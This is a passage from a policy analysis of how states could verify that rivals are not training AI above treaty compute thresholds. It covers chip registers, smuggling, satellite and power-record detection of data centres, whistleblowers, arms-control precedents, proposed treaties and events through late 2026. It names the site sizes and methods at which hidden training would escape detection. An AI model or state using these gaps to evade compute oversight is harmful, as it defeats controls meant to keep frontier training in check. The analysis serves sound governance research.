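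Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a million H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at Meta's speed, three times the highest proposed threshold, so this limit alone cannot support a claim of non-training at any of them.

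"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, because it divided Nvidia's revenue among the largest buyers and did not follow individual chips. It based the division on Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For example, Nvidia said that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026.

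Some of these estimates can be checked against company disclosures. Disclosures by the cloud company CoreWeave show that it added about 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of data centre power capacity during 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI's separate calculation from server specifications gives 1,454 watts. However, Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown by owner for about a quarter of all Nvidia computing capacity.

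The world total is uncertain too. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the database covers only the five largest designers of AI chips. An error of 1% in a total of 20 million H100s would be 200,000 chips, more than 60 times as many as a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs. Much of this uncertainty comes from relying on public information. Governments could get far more exact totals by requiring chipmakers to report how many chips they shipped and buyers to report how many they received.

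#### Chips that left the official channels

Smuggling into China shows how many chips can go missing under existing US export controls. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. The smuggled chips belong to many owners, but the median estimate is enough to do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if the chips were used together.

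Comparing two sets of records can reveal such losses. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. A register would make such comparisons routine. It would be less useful for a chip that disappeared years earlier, since the Verifier would learn only that the chip was missing.

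#### From owners to buildings

The Verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure seems to date from the launch of Epoch AI's data-centre database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 large US sites then held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents.

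The database's coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covers 46% of global AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A copy of the database from a few days earlier covers 99 sites. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

The chips that Epoch AI has not located are not necessarily hidden, because it prioritizes large sites, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later. If an agreement required owners to declare their sites, the share of chips located would rise quickly. A Verifier would then have to find the sites that owners had chosen not to declare, and no one has tested public databases on that task.

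### What a data centre looks like from outside

Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. Analysts look for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The combination of all three distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing the building can hold. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates:

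power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the approximate number of chips.

At Google's site in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A larger error occurred at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

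Finding a site often depends on a tip. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They learned of other sites from company announcements, news reports or social media posts. Companies that want customers and investors have little reason to keep such sites secret, so these successes are weak evidence of how well the method would work against a state that had reason to hide them.

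Outsiders can still learn a good deal about sites in other countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts of power for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images and company disclosures. But some buildings are hard to assess even when their location is known. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans visible from above. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

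An image also cannot show who is using a data centre, or for what. To accuse a state on the basis of images, a Verifier would need a procedure that others could repeat. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### Where detection stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as site size, at which a policy stops being effective. For satellite surveillance, they put it at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, so 10 megawatts may support only about 7,700 H100s.

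The limit comes from one test of a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed the only four below that size, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a whole country for one.

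Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit near this size. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a site that small with a tower would stand out. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

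The table shows how much training each size of site could do at Meta's speed per chip. The power column uses 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| H100s at the site | Power | Visible signs if nobody conceals it | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
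| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a small building | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Extensive cooling equipment, usually with generators and a substation | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

#### The lowest threshold that satellites can support

A site with just under 10,000 H100s might not be recognisable from space, but it could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Satellite images might therefore miss a run that exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since the chips for a 90-day run of that size would draw only about 4 megawatts. The chips for a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would draw only about 0.4 megawatts.

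Even 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is optimistic as the lowest threshold that satellite images could verify, because it assumes a short period and Meta's speed. At that speed, the same site could do 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a full year. According to Epoch AI, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and at the H100's 8-bit peak the site could do 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A cautious Verifier would therefore put this threshold somewhat above 10²⁶ FLOP.

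These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide one, the Verifier cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Of the thresholds in the proposals they compare, only 10²⁷ is higher, and a run lasting a year could exceed it.

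A training run could also use several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better methods for training over slow connections will make any given threshold harder to enforce. The Verifier would then need a limit on the total number of hidden chips rather than on the size of the largest hidden site. Satellite images cannot provide that total, so it would have to come from a register.

The limit rises each year because chips do more computing with the same amount of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, 10 megawatts would support about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days after two years, up from 3 × 10²⁵. Training a system of a given capability also takes less compute over time, which would further increase what could be trained with 10 megawatts.

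The power a hidden site needs also depends on its chips. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia gets fewer than 500. A hidden site with Huawei's chips would need more than twice as much power as one with Colossus 2's chips for the same training run, which would make it easier to find.

#### Power records and other signals

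Electricity companies could help find hidden data centres by searching for large, steady loads. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas data centres run around the clock. But so do refrigerated warehouses, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US authorities have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

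The number of sites to check grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is a manageable list for inspectors. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. At that size, a hidden data centre could resemble any of millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers in the United States alone. If a search of one million such customers wrongly flagged 1%, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buildings that contained no hidden data centre.

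Power records help most in combination with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. However, they require the utilities' cooperation and cover only grid power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some naval reactors can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could probably generate substantial power covertly.

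Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. Vibration and sound sensors may help detect underground sites, which cameras cannot capture, but only if they are placed near a location the Verifier already suspects. Network traffic is a weak signal of hidden chips because most of a training run's data never leaves the site.

These weaknesses affect some of the treaty proposals. Two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain no measures for finding hidden facilities, and one of those two would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten think a low threshold affects the other parts of verification less, since inspectors can monitor each known chip. They do not conclude that research should concentrate on hidden sites, because progress there may be harder.

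### Evidence from people

A hidden data centre needs people to build, supply and run it, and to design the training run. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as ways to learn from these people. They consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

A whistleblower programme would give staff a reason and a confidential way to report breaches of the agreement. It would not make the reports public or accept any other information. International inspectors would also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. Better lie detection might make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept communications or break into computer systems.

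All three methods could also reveal false declarations or unreported work on known chips. The methods need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues think they could be available soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates gathering intelligence from human sources as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation needed.

It is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, since it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting it (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one report would be more than 99% with 500 informed staff but only 18% with 20. If the Prover chose loyal people and each person's chance fell to 0.1%, the chance of a report would be only 39% even with 500 informed staff. People also influence one another, so the real chances could be higher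 or lower.

Human sources may therefore struggle to detect small sites, much as satellites do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces of every kind, since they employ fewer people and attract less attention. But a training run also needs skilled researchers, and their number may not fall in proportion to the number of chips. For this reason, some treaty proposals include monitoring where AI researchers work.

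Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much evidence from witnesses and documents can miss. Indictments and investigative reporting, which rely heavily on both, point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total. Investigators working under an agreement would have better access to witnesses, but a state would also protect a secret project better than a smuggling ring can protect its operations.

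A state can gather intelligence without its rival's consent. But this is also the most adversarial method, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find the results hard to verify. A government that is certain of a violation may fail to convince anyone else if it cannot reveal its source. Whistleblowers inside the accused state may be more convincing, but they need protection from that state.

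The absence of reports is weak evidence unless the Verifier knows that people could have reported safely. Regular interviews help because inspectors can choose whom to question, so the Verifier doesn't have to wait for somebody to come forward.

### A company's inventory and a state's

A company's invoices, delivery records and cloud contracts show which chips it bought, leased or rented, and the sellers can confirm these records. An auditor can also search the company's bank records for payments for chips that appear in none of these documents.

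For some developers, rental contracts matter more than chip purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud companies. An auditor who looked only for purchases would miss these rented chips. Renting also costs much less than buying. At $2 per H100-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes, the 6.9 million H100-hours for a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost about $14 million, compared with $96 million to buy the chips.

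Cloud companies' records would cover most of the computing capacity that a developer rents. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all five reported their customers, a developer would have far fewer places to rent a large cluster without leaving a record. For another rough comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a database of public estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use, whether or not they own it.

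A state has to account for the chips of every company, university, agency and military unit on its territory. That includes chips in foreign-owned data centres, smuggled chips and chips made in its own factories. It must also account for the chips its companies and agencies use abroad. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent leading US chips in other countries, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026.

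No public source provides such an inventory. Epoch AI's ownership data shows which companies own chips but not which countries the chips are in, and US companies often build data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing capacity without information about cloud companies' customers, and calls for rules to collect it.

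A rival may not trust a state's own records, so the state can strengthen its claim by accepting checks that do not depend on them. For example, it could let inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice or interview staff in private. Inspectors can also compare its records with those of other countries. A data centre in Malaysia with an American owner and a Chinese customer should appear in the Malaysian register by location, in the American one by ownership, and in the Chinese one by use. If it were missing from one register, inspectors would know where to start asking questions. This comparison would not reveal chips that all the governments involved had agreed to leave out, or chips in a country that had not joined the agreement.

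## Evidence from arms control and the agreements proposed for AI

Every search for hidden chips leaves some doubt. States have faced similar doubts in arms control for more than sixty years, because many treaties include a promise not to do something, and the other parties must decide how far to believe it.

Arms control treaties differ in what they restrict. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), non-proliferation treaties try to keep the underlying technology away from states, while the bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid a weapon without restricting the technology behind it. New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, capped the number of weapons each side could deploy. A compute threshold most resembles the land-mine ban, since the Prover keeps its chips and promises not to use them to train a system above the threshold. The Verifier therefore cannot treat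 owning the chips as evidence of a violation.

### The test ban of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. These visits would have provided assurance, but also opportunities for espionage. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

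To see how much the difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered, suppose that instruments record 50 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose sites at random. If one tremor was a test, three inspections have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to about 50% and 81%. Seven inspections would probably expose a series of tests, but neither three nor seven inspections would reliably catch a single test. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

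A state usually needs several tests to develop a new weapon, whereas a single training run can produce a forbidden model. A Verifier of non-training cannot count on the Prover repeating the violation. (Random chip inspection avoids this problem because one run occupies thousands of chips.)

The negotiators settled for a narrower treaty, signed in August 1963, that bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. It requires no inspections. Underground testing continued for decades. The equivalent for AI would be a compute threshold high enough that outsiders could check compliance without entering a data centre.

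In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a threshold like the one proposed for AI training. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions. They agreed in advance that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations.

The 1974 treaty came into force only in 1990, after the parties had added on-site measurements and inspections. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats the experiment as a precedent for rivals testing verification methods together.

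### What the IAEA can conclude

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers a closer parallel. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make them but may run reactors and enrichment plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors check a state's accounts using their own measurements, seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material has not been irradiated, the goal is to detect the loss within about a month.

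This method works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements have an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The proposed audits of AI companies have the same weakness, since a 6% error at the largest companies could conceal a training run several times the threshold.

For years the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on nuclear material that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it reports much more of its nuclear industry, including research and making equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces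 of nuclear material.

For a state with only the standard agreement, the agency can conclude that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and inspectors have completed a wider evaluation, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It bases that wider conclusion on finding no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. In recent years it has reached the wider conclusion for only a little over half of the states with both agreements.

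"No indication" means that inspectors searched and found nothing, but they can miss things. In 2011 the agency judged that a building Israel had bombed in Syria in 2007 was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Inspectors had not found it before the bombing. They had fewer powers in Syria because it had not accepted the protocol.

South Africa provides the best precedent for checking a claim about the past. When it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to establish whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever produced. They compared the declared stock with years of operating records from the enrichment plant, much as an auditor would compare a company's training logs with what its chips could have computed. In 1993 the government revealed that it had built six nuclear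 weapons and dismantled them, and it gave inspectors further access. The IAEA eventually found the declared amounts consistent with what the plant could have produced. Even though South Africa wanted to be believed, the agency had warned that it is difficult to confirm that an inventory is complete after a large programme has run for many years.

The IAEA can look for particles of enriched uranium, which can remain on surfaces for years. A verifier of non-training would lack this advantage because chips keep no lasting trace of a training run unless their makers designed them to.

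### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification regime. It prohibits states from making biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same culture may be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

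The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention provided no practical way to settle the dispute. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia finally acknowledged that the military was responsible.

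Governments negotiated a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley argues that the technology made disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls harder to resolve. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons agents, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

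### Assurance and exposure

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. In Daley's summary, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough from its own satellites and spies, and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. An agreement that would benefit both sides can then fail because no level of access is both sufficient for the Verifier and safe for the Prover.

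Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies cause this problem. They assess 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, using two criteria. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A Verifier needs more access when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more secrets when integration is high.

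| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements possible with limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intensive inspections, at an acceptable security risk | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". States could accept intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors see little else. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics, as well as technology, affects the outcome.

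They judge distinguishability by physical features, the way a technology is developed, how states deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. A large AI data centre does well on physical features because it is big and uses a lot of power, but badly on conversion speed because an operator can switch the same chips from serving customers to training without changing the building. Integration is also high. Daley notes that one cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

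Verifying a non-training agreement requires both counting chips and finding out what they computed. By these criteria, counting chips resembles verifying a missile treaty, but finding out what they computed is much closer to the dead zone. Inference-only chips would help by making the permitted use physically different from the forbidden one.

An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy calls arms control for AI a category error. It argues that counting and capping suits classes of weapons, but that AI is a general-purpose capability and states are competing over industrial inputs such as compute, factories, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to any treaty that tries to cap what AI can do. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training compute, because compute can be counted, though the relationship between compute and capability changes over time.

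### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse in AI. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

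Better analysis can let a rival learn more from the same compliance data. A series of brief compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, these reports and records might reveal when a new model is due. The Prover also has to consider what a rival with better AI will be able to infer from stored data in ten years.

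Daley therefore wants "filterable" monitoring, in which the technology and the institutions separate the compliance result from everything else. The Prover could check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filterable monitoring also cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn in other ways.

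The comparison with nuclear arms control is imperfect. Some nuclear treaties rested on rough parity, with each side able to destroy the other. Daley accepts that a large enough lead in AI might be decisive and lasting, which would leave the leader little reason to agree to restraint. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP also permits more capable models as training methods improve, whereas a limit of 150 kilotons restricts much the same explosion every year.

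Private companies also have an unusually large role. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. A state may sign the agreement, but its companies would hold most of the records and carry out much of the verification.

### Three agreements that would need the proof

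No government has signed an agreement that requires proof of non-training. The proposals differ in how much the Prover would have to show. The most detailed is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Daley analyses a weaker bargain in which the United States and China warn each other before large training runs. In Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe a "hardwired pause" that would halt frontier training for a decade or more.

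| | Draft treaty | Advance warning | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the Prover must show** | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no unapproved run above 10²² | No undeclared run above an agreed size | No new frontier training and no production of training-capable chips |
| **To whom** | A coalition body, with the United States and China also checking for themselves | A technical secretariat that both states govern | The participating states, through monitoring still to be designed |
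| **How soon** | Continuously, with inspectors on site at first | Before a run starts, with checks while it continues | Before a run that might take months or years has finished |
| **If doubt remains** | Challenge inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project | Managed access, then penalties that increase in steps | Possible collapse of the agreement and loss of its benefits |

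#### The draft treaty

Article IV sets the training limits, and Article VII covers verifying how chips are used. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is below the compute used to train several existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers could keep using these models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

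Under the treaty, no group of more than 16 H100-equivalents could operate outside a monitored facility. At the speed Meta reached, 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, and even at their theoretical 8-bit peak they would need a year. But at Meta's speed they could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the treaty would depend on other evidence, such as whistleblower reports, to find unapproved runs just above that threshold.

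Inside monitored facilities, verification would start by determining whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Inspectors would have continuing physical access until chips with tamper-resistant monitoring were available. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better training methods could make a fixed compute limit ineffective.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Each country would support the other's independent verification, so neither would have to accept an international body's verdict. This may suit governments that do not trust each other, but two Verifiers working from different intelligence could reach opposite conclusions about the same Prover. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could leak sensitive information and would mean giving up the US lead. They also say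 the political will for it does not exist and propose introducing it in stages.

#### Advance warning

Daley asks less of the Prover, which could train models of any size if it declared large runs beforehand and accepted monitoring. The Prover would still have to show that it had made no *undeclared* run above the threshold. The Verifier would still need an inventory, usage records and a search for hidden chips. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records.

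The Prover has less to gain from cheating, since it can do the same training run openly. But declaring the run reveals the Prover's plans, which a state that expects to win the race may want to keep secret.

Under this agreement, a monthly inspection could come too late, because 100,000 H100s running at Meta's speed would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Daley says that finding a run only afterwards would provide information but no warning. He wants evidence from the chips during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties that start with additional inspections or a suspension of market access.

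#### A long pause

A pause on frontier models would set a much higher compute limit than the draft treaty, at least at first. The article in Mint relies on a training run that large being hard to disguise, and accepts that inspectors might never find a small one on a single computer.

They argue that states would keep to the pause because they are in a repeated game, where a gain from cheating today can cost more in later years if the agreement collapses. This is Cankaya's condition for deterrence, with the lost benefits of the pause as the cost of being caught. If every year counts equally, cheating does not pay when:

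chance of detection × yearly benefit of the pause × years remaining > gain from cheating

If cheating had a 50% chance of being detected and the agreement had ten years left, cheating would be worthwhile only if it gained more than five years' worth of the agreement's benefits. With one year left, it would have to gain only more than half a year's worth. A pause with a fixed end date could therefore become less stable as the date approached.

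The argument also assumes that a violator can be punished later. If a secret training run gave the violator a permanent advantage, the other side might have no effective response. The paper adds that leaders may lack the patience for long-term cooperation. Companies with existing frontier models could also become privileged monopolists unless regulators intervened.

### How much doubt an agreement can bear

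In 1988 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze said that verification is effective if a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Under this standard, the Verifier can miss breaches that are too small to be militarily significant.

A low compute threshold can help here. If models became dangerous only at 10²⁷ FLOP, a party to the draft treaty could tolerate some doubt about runs just above 10²⁴. It would need to be nearly certain only about runs hundreds of times larger, which are much easier to find. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit partly because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The margin between the threshold and that scale shrinks as training methods improve.

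The acceptable level of doubt is also open to political manipulation. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which includes the dispute over cavity decoupling, a way to weaken a test's seismic signal by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard the deception would be.

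Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds. Governments would have to agree in advance how large a run they must detect, with what probability, and how quickly. They would also need rules for adding up runs spread over several sites, and for deciding when progress had made the threshold obsolete. He proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test possible evasion methods, then publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep the methods secret.

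The longer an agreement lasts, the greater the chance of at least one false alarm. If a monthly check wrongly suggests a violation 1% of the time, that chance reaches about 70% over ten years. The parties to the 1974 test treaty had agreed on their rule about small breaches before any dispute arose, so they could use it to keep such alarms from ending the treaty.

### The politics up to December 2026

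In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter. According to AI Futures Project, which quotes the letter, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These tools are meant to make restraint possible, and verification would be one of the main ones.

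In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. According to Il Giornale's *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia*, he suggested an arrangement with China modelled on the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces. The arrangement would limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors.

Governments have agreed to much less than has been proposed. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At a summit in Washington later that week, the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments'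 statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither quoted passage limits training or provides for inspections.

The channel could still produce some of the systems and rules needed for advance warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

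Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

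Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. The new restrictions may weaken China's position, but they could also remove a source of evidence, because foreign cloud companies keep records of what their customers rent. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

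On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible US legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main ideas, including mandatory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

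Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is a small claim of non-training, and the press reports mention no outside check of it. Any such law would depend on the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

### Whether verification can lead to restraint

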